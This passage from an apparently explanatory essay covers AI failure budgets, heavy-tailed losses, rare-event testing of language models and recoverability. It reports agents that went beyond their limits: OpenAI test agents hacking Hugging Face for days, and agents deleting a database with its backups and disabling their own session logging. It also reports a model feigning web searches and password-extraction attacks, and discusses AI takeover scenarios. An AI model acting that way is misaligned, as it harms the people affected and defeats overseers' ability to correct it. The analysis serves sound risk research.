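The judge is instructed to consider context, so deleting test data should score lower in severity than deleting a customer's records. A task with several errors takes the weight of the worst one. The safety score is 1 minus the product of probability and average severity, with the weights used as the severity values.

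On the customer-service benchmark, every model's most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund.

The weights are a weak basis for a failure budget. Suppose one agent makes a minor error in 4% of its tasks and another destroys important data in 1%. Both have a safety score of 0.99, because 0.04 × 0.25 and 0.01 × 1 both equal 0.01. One loss of important data therefore counts as much as four minor errors, whereas in the fleet example one serious failure counts as much as a million slips.

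The safety score is separate from the overall reliability score, but it is also an average, so a rare disaster can barely change it. The scale also mixes severity with recoverability, placing "recoverable issues" near the bottom and irreversible changes to data near the top. A budget that later gave recoverable failures less weight would count recoverability twice.

The researchers acknowledge that an AI judge may be unreliable and that their choice of metrics is subjective. They tested each benchmark with only one agent design, so other designs might produce a different mix of errors. The scores are still more informative than a plain success rate for comparing models on ordinary tasks.

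### How the weighting changes what gets fixed

Suppose the company with the agent fleet can afford one of three repairs. Checks on filing would halve the number of slips. Shutdown limits, which stop agents from closing a factory without permission, would halve the number of serious failures. Better containment would reduce the yearly chance of existential catastrophe by a tenth, from 1 in 10,000 to 0.9 in 10,000. As before, the company prices a catastrophe at $1 trillion.

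The table shows how much each repair achieves under four weightings. The last two use cost in dollars instead of deaths in the FN formula.

| Repair | Plain count of failures avoided | Agent benchmark weights (0.25 for a slip, 1 for the rest) | Cost avoided (a = 1) | Cost squared (a = 2), with filing checks as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing checks | 500,000 | 125,000 | $5 million | 1 |
| Shutdown limits | 5 | 5 | $50 million | 10 million |
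| Containment | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | $10 million | 200 billion |

A plain count puts the filing checks first. So do the benchmark weights, because a maximum ratio of four to one can't make up for a hundred thousand times as many slips. If the company weights failures by cost, the shutdown limits come first and the filing checks last. If it squares the cost, containment comes first, with a weighted total 20,000 times that of the shutdown limits.

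The price put on extinction matters as much as the exponent. A price of $1 trillion for human extinction is only $125 for each person alive. HSE's withdrawn guidance valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that rate, 8 billion deaths would cost about £13 quadrillion (1.3 × 10¹⁶), and with a = 1 containment would be worth about £130 billion a year, putting it first by a factor of more than a thousand. A company that values lives at the usual rate therefore doesn't need an extra penalty for large accidents to put containment first.

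However, the weighted total would then depend almost entirely on the estimate that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the figure the company knows least about. If the true chance were ten thousand times lower, containment would be worth about £13 million a year and the shutdown limits would be the better choice. The company couldn't tell from its error log which estimate was right. With separate limits for each class, as in aviation, it could at least manage its slips and factory closures using numbers it can measure, while people debate the catastrophe estimate separately.

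## Heavy-tailed losses and rare failures

In the fleet example, every serious failure costs $10 million. Real failures of the same kind vary in size, sometimes enormously. A loss distribution has a heavy tail if very large losses are common enough to dominate the average. When the tail is heavy, a company that counts each failure at its average cost needs to know about losses that may never have appeared in its records.

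### Pareto tails

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss X exceeds x is:

P(X > x) = (m/x)ᵃ

Here m is the smallest possible loss. The exponent a works as it does in a frequency–fatality limit line, so a higher value makes large losses rarer. Regulators choose the exponent of a limit line, but here it describes the actual distribution of losses.

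The average loss is am/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite if a is 1 or less. At a = 1, for example, every tenfold range of losses adds the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many such ranges.

Real harm does have an end. Suppose each failure kills at least one person and at most the 8 billion people alive. The average is then m plus the area under (m/x)ᵃ between m and the cap, which is finite for any exponent:

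| Exponent a | Median deaths | Chance of more than 1,000 deaths | Chance that everyone dies | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1 in 1 million | About 10⁻²⁰ | About 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 billion | About 24 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 89,000 | About 179,000 |

The median failure kills a handful of people in every row, but the average death toll varies by a factor of about 90,000 across the rows. With a = 0.5, half of the average comes from the one failure in 89,000 that kills everyone.

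### Why past losses understate the average

At ten serious failures a year, the fleet would take a century to accumulate a record of 1,000 such failures. With a = 2, the average of that record will usually be close to the true average of 2. With a = 0.5, the record has an even chance of averaging below about 3,500 deaths, a fiftieth of the true average, and only about a 7% chance of averaging above the true average.

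The errors cancel out across all possible records because a few contain losses large enough to offset the underestimates in the others. But a company has only one record, and it is probably too low. Extinction makes this worse because nobody would survive to read a record that included it. The records people could read would average about 89,000 deaths, half the true figure.

The company could estimate the exponent from its losses and use it to calculate the average, instead of averaging the losses directly. This uses the data better, but it assumes that the same exponent holds for losses far larger than any in the record.

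### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found that uncertainty about how widely the possible damage from warming varies fattens the tail of the damage distribution. Scientists have to estimate this spread from limited data. Each estimate they can't rule out might imply a thin tail, but averaging over all of them gives a fatter one. Weitzman found that this fattening remains even after scientists update their estimates on new evidence in the standard Bayesian way.

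Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines the fat tail with a common assumption in economics, that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The harm from the worst outcomes then grows faster than their probability falls, as it does in a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a below 1. The expected loss is therefore infinite, which implies that society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

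Nordhaus (2010), another economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion. The expected loss is finite if the tail is thin enough or if ruin counts as a finite loss. An infinite expected loss is also useless for choosing between actions. If each of the fleet's ten billion yearly actions carries some tiny chance of extinction, and extinction counts as infinitely bad, then every action, reckless or careful, has an infinite expected loss.

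Weitzman (2011) answered that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. Dethier thinks the two economists disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities should count in political decisions. This seems right for AI too. Someone can accept the mathematics and still doubt that a government should spend money on a scenario whose probability nobody can estimate.

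Capping the loss at extinction makes the average loss finite, so the company can compare costs and benefits again. The comparison still depends heavily on the exponent a, and for a heavy enough tail it also depends on the cap. Counting future people as well might raise the cap from 8 billion deaths to a million times that number. The average would then stay at about 2 for a = 2, but it would rise from 24 to 38 for a = 1 and from 179,000 to 179 million for a = 0.5. A cap is therefore a good mathematical answer to the theorem, but the company still has to decide how bad extinction is.

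### Are AI losses heavy-tailed?

Researchers have fitted Pareto-like tails to the death tolls of wars and epidemics, and to the number of records exposed in data breaches. Some of the fitted tail exponents are below 1. If AI failures resembled these events, the average of past losses would be a poor guide to future losses.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI failures are comparable to wars, epidemics and data breaches. Wars draw in allies, infections multiply, and a thief who gets into a database can often take all of it, but a mistaken refund by an AI agent doesn't grow in any of these ways. Historians have recorded wars and epidemics for centuries, whereas capable AI agents are only a few years old. Companies don't report every AI failure, and there is no agreed scale for comparing the ones they do report. The largest losses people worry about have not happened, so no collection of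 incidents could include them.

Researchers have measured extreme behaviour in AI models more directly, although behaviour is not the same as harm. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models write extremely long replies, which are expensive to produce. Every model wrote them, at rates that varied substantially between models and sets of prompts. They caution that these rates don't show how often models write such replies in ordinary use.

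The case for heavy tails in AI therefore rests mainly on mechanisms by which a small failure could become a very large one.

### What could make the tail heavier

Many organisations may run copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of destroying a customer's database, at a cost of $1 million. If they fail independently, about one database is lost in an average year, and the chance of losing more than ten in a year is about 1 in 100 million. If all the copies share a flaw that one event can trigger, no databases are lost in 999 years out of 1,000, and all 1,000 are lost in the other year, at a cost of $1 billion. The average cost is $1 million a year in both cases.

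Some evidence suggests that copies of the same model would fail together. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three fairly small models many versions of the same school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. Running a model many times and taking the majority answer removed its random errors but left the systematic ones. A second copy that checks the first could therefore miss the same errors.

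Shared flaws also have an advantage, because one repair can fix every copy. Whether this helps depends on how quickly the damage spreads. Suppose the damage from a fault doubles at regular intervals until someone stops it, and the chance of stopping it in the next minute is the same however long it has been running. Most faults end early, but a few go through many doublings. The final losses then follow a Pareto distribution with the exponent:

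a = doubling time / (0.69 × average time to stop the fault)

If the damage doubles every hour and people take an hour on average to stop it, a is about 1.4, and the average loss is finite even without a cap. If they take three hours, a is about 0.5, as in the bottom row of the table. A modest delay can therefore greatly increase the average loss. The fleet takes about 19,000 actions a minute, so a fault could spread a long way before anyone reads the first alert.

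A real fault eventually stops doubling because there is nothing left for it to damage, and an agent's access to other systems largely determines when that happens. An agent that can only file invoices can at worst misfile many of them, while a similar mistake by an agent that operates a power grid could cut off hospitals and water supplies. Limits on access, such as the $50,000 cap on each order in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, shorten the tail without requiring an estimate of its exponent.

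### How much a clean test can prove

If failures are independent and each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who has seen no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A million clean actions put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in a million. The fleet takes ten billion actions a year, so one clean year lowers the limit to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per action, which is still compatible with three catastrophes a year. To show that the fleet's rate of unrecoverable failures is no higher than 10⁻¹⁴ per action, the company would need 3 × 10¹⁴ clean actions, which would take the fleet 30,000 years. The clean record therefore can't show that the true rate is much lower, though the company may have other reasons to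 believe it is.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that failures are independent, that the failure rate never changes, and that someone would notice every failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists dependence, drift and errors in judging the outputs among the uncertainties that an estimate of a language model's reliability must account for. When the company replaces its model, it also has to judge how much of the old model's record still applies.

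Measuring a failure rate precisely takes even more trials than bounding it. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about ten million samples.

These gaps matter because a model is used so many times after release. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a prompt that makes a model misbehave and occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts after release would include it about a hundred times.

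### Testing on realistic conversations

Making a test resemble real use can make it more informative. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often the model would misbehave after release.

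Across three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate OpenAI later observed. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the method was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, although it did better where the rate had changed markedly.

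This accuracy is useful for a budget of common failures, but it doesn't extend to the rarest ones, because a failure has to occur in the simulation to be counted. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would be unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

### Making rare failures more common

Importance sampling makes rare failures easier to measure by deliberately producing more of them and then correcting for the excess. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models to make them less safe, collected their harmful replies, and weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered one. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of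 a failure.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also found that judging a model by a single answer to each request can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

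Small changes in wording mattered even more. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer 5 times in a trillion. For a reworded version with much the same meaning, the estimate was 1.5 times in a thousand, or 300 million times higher. A company that tested only the first wording would have badly underestimated its risk. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings and an AI judge that recognises harm. The researchers tested it on single replies, not on agents taking long series of actions.

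Kim and colleagues used a related method that learns which inputs cause errors and concentrates testing on them. At best, it needed 156 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. But they excluded combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures for a reliable estimate, and a catastrophe that has never happened would be excluded for the same reason.

Researchers have tried to estimate much lower probabilities in small models, where they can check the answers by brute force. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity, and found that importance sampling tended to do better. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. In that range, methods that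 searched for inputs that caused the event often found none and gave an estimate of zero, while one of the alternatives tended to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risk may reasonably prefer to overestimate it. A company setting a failure budget should do the same for unrecoverable failures, since wrongly estimating the risk at zero would let it carry on as if there were none.

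### Forecasting from near misses

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. The alternative is to measure how close a model comes to failing and extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known method of this kind, developed mostly at Anthropic.

They begin by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. This provides information even if the model never actually misbehaves in the test. They convert each probability into a score:

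ψ = −log(−log p)

They plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect the points to lie near a straight line. Extending the line forecasts the worst prompt's score among many more prompts than they tested.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using older Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In the main tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking answers, but only on artificial multiple-choice questions.

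The forecasts assume that the line stays straight far beyond the test and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst behaviour. Schwarzer and Niekum built a case where the second assumption usually fails. They told a model to keep a password secret and then tried to extract it, with an especially effective type of attack making up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the line described only the weaker attacks.

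The forecasts also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

The company running the fleet would have to extrapolate much further than anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts up to a thousand times beyond their test sets, but going from a million tested actions to a failure that happens once in 10¹⁴ requires extrapolating by a factor of a hundred million. The forecasts also cover only how often a model does something, not how much damage follows. Even with a perfect forecast, the company would have to estimate the severity of each failure, including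 the exponent of its tail.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In the password test, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made the worst leaks far less likely. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The training also needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In an earlier version without the safeguard, the forecasts improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. A company that rewarded its engineers for accurate forecasts would therefore need a separate limit on risk.

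## How AI errors get corrected in time

Correcting an error is a race against the harm it causes. Someone has to notice the error, stop it from doing more damage and repair the damage already done. Meanwhile the harm spreads, and at some point it may become permanent. If detection takes D hours, containment C hours and repair R hours, and the harm becomes permanent after H hours, people can recover only if:

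D + C + R < H

The means of repair, such as a backup or a working connection, must also survive the error. Recoverability is the probability that both conditions hold.

D is the detection delay, the time from a failure to someone noticing it. Suppose one of the fleet's agents wrongly deletes a customer's files, and the cloud provider permanently erases deleted files after 48 hours. The company needs an hour to stop the agent and six hours to restore the files, so someone has to notice within 41 hours. If an auditor checks once a week and always spots missing files, the chance of noticing in time is 41 in 168, or about 24%. Daily checks would raise it to 100% without making the agent any more reliable. With weekly checks, cutting the restoration time from six hours to one would raise the chance only to 27%.

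### How long errors go unnoticed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing unnamed people familiar with the investigation, also reports that OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

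The detection delay therefore depended on who was monitoring. Hugging Face knew within five days of the start, while OpenAI took nine. A failure budget that relied on OpenAI's monitoring would have shown no problem for nine days, during which the fictional fleet would take about 250 million actions.

Agents often notice their own mistakes late or not at all. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, operated computers or analysed biological data. After its first mistake, an agent never noticed the error in 38.5% of runs and never solved the task in 69.5%. Without an error message, an agent caught its mistake only about one time in seven. Mistakes also led to more mistakes, with a step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. In 84% of the failed software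 and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct, so someone who checked only the end of the run would have missed the failure.

Outside feedback made a large difference. The software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, since they had less feedback on whether a fix had worked. This gives companies a reason to invest in automatic tests of an agent's work rather than rely on the agent to check itself.

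These figures measure whether the agent finished its task, not whether anyone undid the harm. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in all, and two AI judges rated 75% of them irreversible. The judges disagreed more about unsafe actions than about anything else, so that percentage is rough.

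A second AI could watch for such mistakes, but general-purpose models aren't yet good at it. The best of six leading models identified the first mistake in fewer than a third of the failed software and computer-use runs. A much smaller model trained for the task did better, which suggests that companies can shorten detection delays without waiting for more capable models.

### Reversibility classes

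A company can also estimate before an action how hard a mistake would be to repair. Waghmare and Sufi's five reversibility classes each come with a suggested rule:

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The acting party can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify someone |
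| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask first, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone |

In their draft ratings of 536 software tools that agents can use, 62% are in R0 and about 21% in R4. Severity is assessed separately from these classes, so a mistake in a low class can still be serious. If an agent wrongly cancels a patient's prescription, a pharmacist can reissue it (R2), but the patient could become seriously ill first.

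Waghmare and Sufi's experiments also show that a repair can cause new damage. In one, an agent changed a file, and then someone else edited it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change but also erased the later edit in all eight trials. A more careful method merged the two versions and kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. Repair can therefore get harder the longer it is delayed, even if the original damage isn't spreading, because other people build on the changed file.

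The same action can belong in different classes on different systems. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A company that relies on an undo command needs to test it on the system its agents use.

### Whether agents can repair their errors

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested what happens after an agent makes a mistake. They collected 129 errors, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line, that agents had made on simulated tasks. They restored each system to its state just after the error and had other models continue from there. Twelve models made 5,760 attempts in total, each with one of four levels of help: none, a notice that an error had occurred, the location of the error, or a repair plan.

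A complete recovery required the model to fix the error, leave protected data intact and finish the original task. If there was a simulated user, the model also had to tell the user about the error and follow the company's policies. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with a plan.

Some of those errors had no possible fix, so Dokme and colleagues also looked separately at errors they had already fixed themselves. There were 37 such errors in two of the three test sets. GPT-6.1-sol, the best model, completed 54% of the recoveries when given a plan with instructions for the fix. Six of the twelve models completed fewer than 10%.

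Knowing about an error did little to help most models correct it. Overall, the models corrected about 2% of errors whether they had no help, were told there was an error or were told exactly where it was. With a plan for the repair, they corrected 11%. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception and improved when it knew the location. Only alerting an agent to its mistake may therefore do little good unless a person or another system can work out the repair.

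Completing the task was also a poor sign that a model had corrected its error. In the third test set, 40 of the 84 attempts that completed the task left the original error in place, including cases where a duplicate payment remained. Some models fixed an error and then undid the fix.

In 30 of the original runs, the researchers checked step by step whether repair was still possible. In nine, they could pinpoint when it became impossible, and each time it was at the mistaken action itself. H was therefore zero, and even instant detection would have been too late. Fourteen other errors were still fixable when the run ended. The test can't show how common either kind is in practice, because the researchers selected the errors and the systems were simulated. It does show that some of an agent's errors need faster repair, while others have to be prevented by blocking the action beforehand.

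### A proposed law of recoverability

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a formula for how well agents recover when a software tool fails, for example by returning an error. They first calculate an efficiency score:

efficiency = success rate / (1 + 0.5 × cost)

The cost is the amount of text the agent processes and writes, as a fraction of the largest amount in any run. They then predict the agent's "regret", meaning how much worse it does than the best possible recovery method:

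regret = 10 × (1 − efficiency)

Their most successful method had an efficiency of 0.814, so the formula predicts a regret of 1.86, and they report 1.87. For all five methods they compared, the predictions were within 5% of the reported values.

This fit is less impressive than it looks. Nobody knows the best possible method, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measured regret against the best method they had tested. That method should therefore have zero regret, yet the lowest value in their comparison is 1.87. They acknowledge that using the same reference throughout may explain some of the close fit, and they have not tested the formula with another reference.

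The formula also leaves out how much harm a failure causes and whether it can be reversed, which are the most important factors in a failure budget. It measures only the length of the agent's text, so a failed weather query and a failed command to a power station count the same. It assumes that this length has an upper limit at each step and that errors don't permanently change the system. If independent tests confirm the formula, it could help a company predict how well its agents will cope with unreliable tools, but not whether anyone could reverse a serious accident.

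### When an error destroys the means of repair

NASA lost its Viking 1 lander on Mars in 1982 even though engineers noticed the problem almost immediately. Mudgway (1983) describes the loss in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*. Engineers sent the lander new charging instructions on 19 November because its batteries were wearing out. (NASA gives 11 November as the lander's last day of operation.) The instructions overwrote the data that kept the antenna pointing at Earth. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna, so the update left engineers no way to send a correction.

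The expected signal did not arrive, and the project declared an emergency the next day. Engineers soon worked out the cause. They calculated where the antenna might be pointing and tried for months to get a command through. They eventually wrote new software that let them send 30 commands every 20 minutes, but gave up in March 1983.

The lander had another safeguard, which engineers had added earlier in 1982. They had programmed it to start transmitting by itself if it received no signal for about two months. JPL, which ran the mission, still planned to listen for that transmission in May, according to its *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983). But the safeguard was meant for a broken receiver, and the transmission would have gone out through the same misdirected antenna.

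*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), uses the case to argue that a remote system remains out of reach even if engineers can send it updates, because an error can disable the means of updating it. This is a good argument against treating a system as safe just because its makers can patch it, though not against patches, which had helped to keep the lander working. The comparison doesn't show how likely an AI system is to fail in this way.

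On a small scale, AI agents have already damaged the means of correcting their errors. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database deleted the backups in the same call, and an agent in one run that Rahman and colleagues studied shut down the program recording its session. A company can reduce this danger by keeping backups, logs and shutdown controls where its agents can't change them. It should also avoid Viking's arrangement, in which all the safeguards depended on one part.

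### Christiano's low-stakes condition

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a condition under which people could rely on correcting an AI's mistakes after the fact. He called a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions can do lasting damage before people retrain the system. In that case, only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. It may perform badly for a while when it encounters something new, but people can retrain it on what happened and lose little in the meantime. The condition requires that no AI can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, since either could end their ability to correct it.

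Christiano compares the system with one that always acts as people want. His target is for the total shortfall to stay within:

O(ρk√T)

- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is an upper limit on how much any one decision can matter. It bounds the difference in expected value between two possible choices, assuming the system behaves well afterwards.
- k is the delay before the system learns from a decision, counted in further decisions.
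- O means "up to a constant factor", so the actual limit is some fixed multiple of ρk√T.

The product ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before it learns from a mistake. The square root comes from the mathematics of systems that learn as they go. Their average performance improves with experience, so the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

Suppose no decision can affect more than a billionth of all value (ρ = 10⁻⁹), the system learns after 1,000 further decisions (k = 10³), and it makes ten billion decisions (T = 10¹⁰). The square root of T is 10⁵, so the shortfall is:

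10⁻⁹ × 10³ × 10⁵ = 0.1

The system would lose at most about a tenth of all value, up to the constant factor. That is still an enormous loss, but without learning, ten billion decisions that each lost a billionth of all value could in theory add up to ten times the total.

If one decision could destroy everything, then ρ = 1 and the formula limits the loss to 100 million times all value. This limit is useless because the loss can't exceed all value anyway. Retraining can't help if the first serious mistake leaves nobody to retrain the AI.

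The formula also shows how much detection delay matters. The fleet takes about 300 actions a second, so k = 1,000 would mean learning from each mistake within about three seconds. If the company took a week, k would be about 190 million. To keep the limit at a tenth of all value, no action could affect more than about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of that value, which is roughly 190,000 times stricter than at k = 1,000.

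Christiano offers this as a target, not a guarantee. The standard proof covers simpler mathematical problems and excludes neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for them. The argument also assumes that the people training the system can tell good decisions from bad ones. He acknowledges that if they can't, harm could build up through many small decisions.

### Weighting by recoverability or setting a separate limit

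The simplest way to include recoverability in a failure budget is to charge each failure:

severity × (1 − recoverability)

Suppose the fleet's company applies this to three kinds of failure, again with invented numbers:

| Failure | Expected number a year | Severity of each | Recoverability | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to the wrong account | 1,000 | $10,000 | 95% | $500,000 |
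| Week-long factory closures | 10 | $10 million | 100% | $0 |
| Leaks of customer data | 0.1 | $4 million | 0% | $400,000 |

The zero for factory closures is wrong because the company loses $100 million a year, even though the factories all reopen and it compensates everyone affected. The formula should count the cost of disruption and repair in full, and discount only the harm that would last if the repair failed. With that change, the formula again puts the cost of the closures at $100 million.

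Even then, the company can trade one kind of failure for another. If its bank gets better at recalling payments and recoverability rises from 95% to 99%, the charge for payments falls by $400,000. The company could then let the expected number of leaks double without exceeding its old total. That may be acceptable if $4 million can make up for a leak, but the same trade isn't acceptable for a failure that no amount of money would put right.

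The weighted charge is also very sensitive to small disagreements when recovery looks likely. If one expert puts recoverability at 99% and another at 99.9%, the first expert's charge is ten times the second's. For a very severe failure, that difference could decide whether the company is within its budget. Recoverability also depends on what else is going wrong. A team that can restore one database in six hours may be unable to restore a thousand in time if every copy of a model fails at once.

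With a separate limit on irreversible failures, the company couldn't use good performance on payments to offset leaks. It could cap expected leaks at 0.1 a year, for example. It would still have to estimate how often leaks happen, but it wouldn't need a precise figure for the chance of repairing each one.

The drawback is that the fleet would take about 80 million irreversible actions a year at the rate in Anthropic's sample, most of them trivial. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each one, the company would need about 370 full-time reviewers, who would probably soon stop reading carefully. The separate limit therefore needs to cover only irreversible failures that would do serious harm. A mistaken email can go in the weighted account with the other small failures.

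Weighting has the advantage of rewarding a company for gradual improvements in detection and repair. A separate limit can reward some of the same work if a better safeguard moves an action out of the irreversible class. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an edit to a private file can move to R1 if the system first saves a copy and confirms the save. If the save fails, the edit returns to its original class. Their rules combine the two approaches, since agents can take R2 actions within a pre-approved budget but can never take an R4 action alone.

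## What makes an AI catastrophe unrecoverable

A catastrophe is unrecoverable only if something permanently blocks recovery. People who fail to correct an AI error in time may still recover from the damage later, even if it takes generations. The obstacle to recovery differs across Ord's three forms of existential catastrophe. After extinction, nobody is left to recover. After an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, people survive but lack what they need to rebuild, such as a climate in which they can farm. In an unrecoverable dystopia, people might have the means to build something better, but a regime or a machine stops them.

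AI could combine these obstacles. Unlike an asteroid, a hostile AI system could keep doing damage after the initial disaster. It might sabotage power stations as fast as people repaired them, so a collapse that humanity could otherwise have reversed would last as long as the AI did. Estimates of how well people would recover from an asteroid or a nuclear war may therefore be too optimistic for an AI catastrophe.

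### Recoverable by whom, to what state and by when

Suppose an AI-designed pandemic kills half of humanity. About 4 billion people would be left, roughly as many as were alive in 1974. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to 8 billion in about 70 years. The deaths would be irreversible and the disaster would be by far the worst in history, but it would be a sub-existential catastrophe because humanity would very probably recover.

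A century of AI-enforced dictatorship is harder to classify, because the answer depends on how long the budget allows for recovery. Humanity recovers when the regime falls, but almost everyone who was an adult when it began will have died under it. The dictatorship would count as unrecoverable if the budget allowed 50 years, but not if it allowed 1,000. If such a regime had a 1% chance of falling each year, it would have a 63% chance of falling within a century and would almost certainly fall within a millennium.

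If AI systems took control and governed well, everyone might be healthy, rich and free to live as they liked, but unable to change who was in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that control always depends on who has it and at what level. In this example, individuals would have more control over their daily lives than they do now, but humanity would have lost control over its future. The paper also describes three kinds of disempowerment from earlier work by Bales: AI systems might dominate people, make them unable to get what they want, or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. Benevolent AI rule best fits the last kind.

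Whether benevolent rule by an AI is an existential catastrophe depends on whether humanity's potential includes governing itself. Someone who cares only about welfare might call the outcome a success. Even without settling that moral question, people can ask whether humanity could take back control if it wanted to. If it could, the AI's rule is not yet permanent, however much people rely on it.

If one nation or culture is destroyed, humanity keeps its potential, but that nation or culture never recovers. Outsiders might use books and recordings to keep its language alive, but this partial recovery would not bring back the people who spoke it. A failure budget based only on whether humanity recovers would give this loss no weight.

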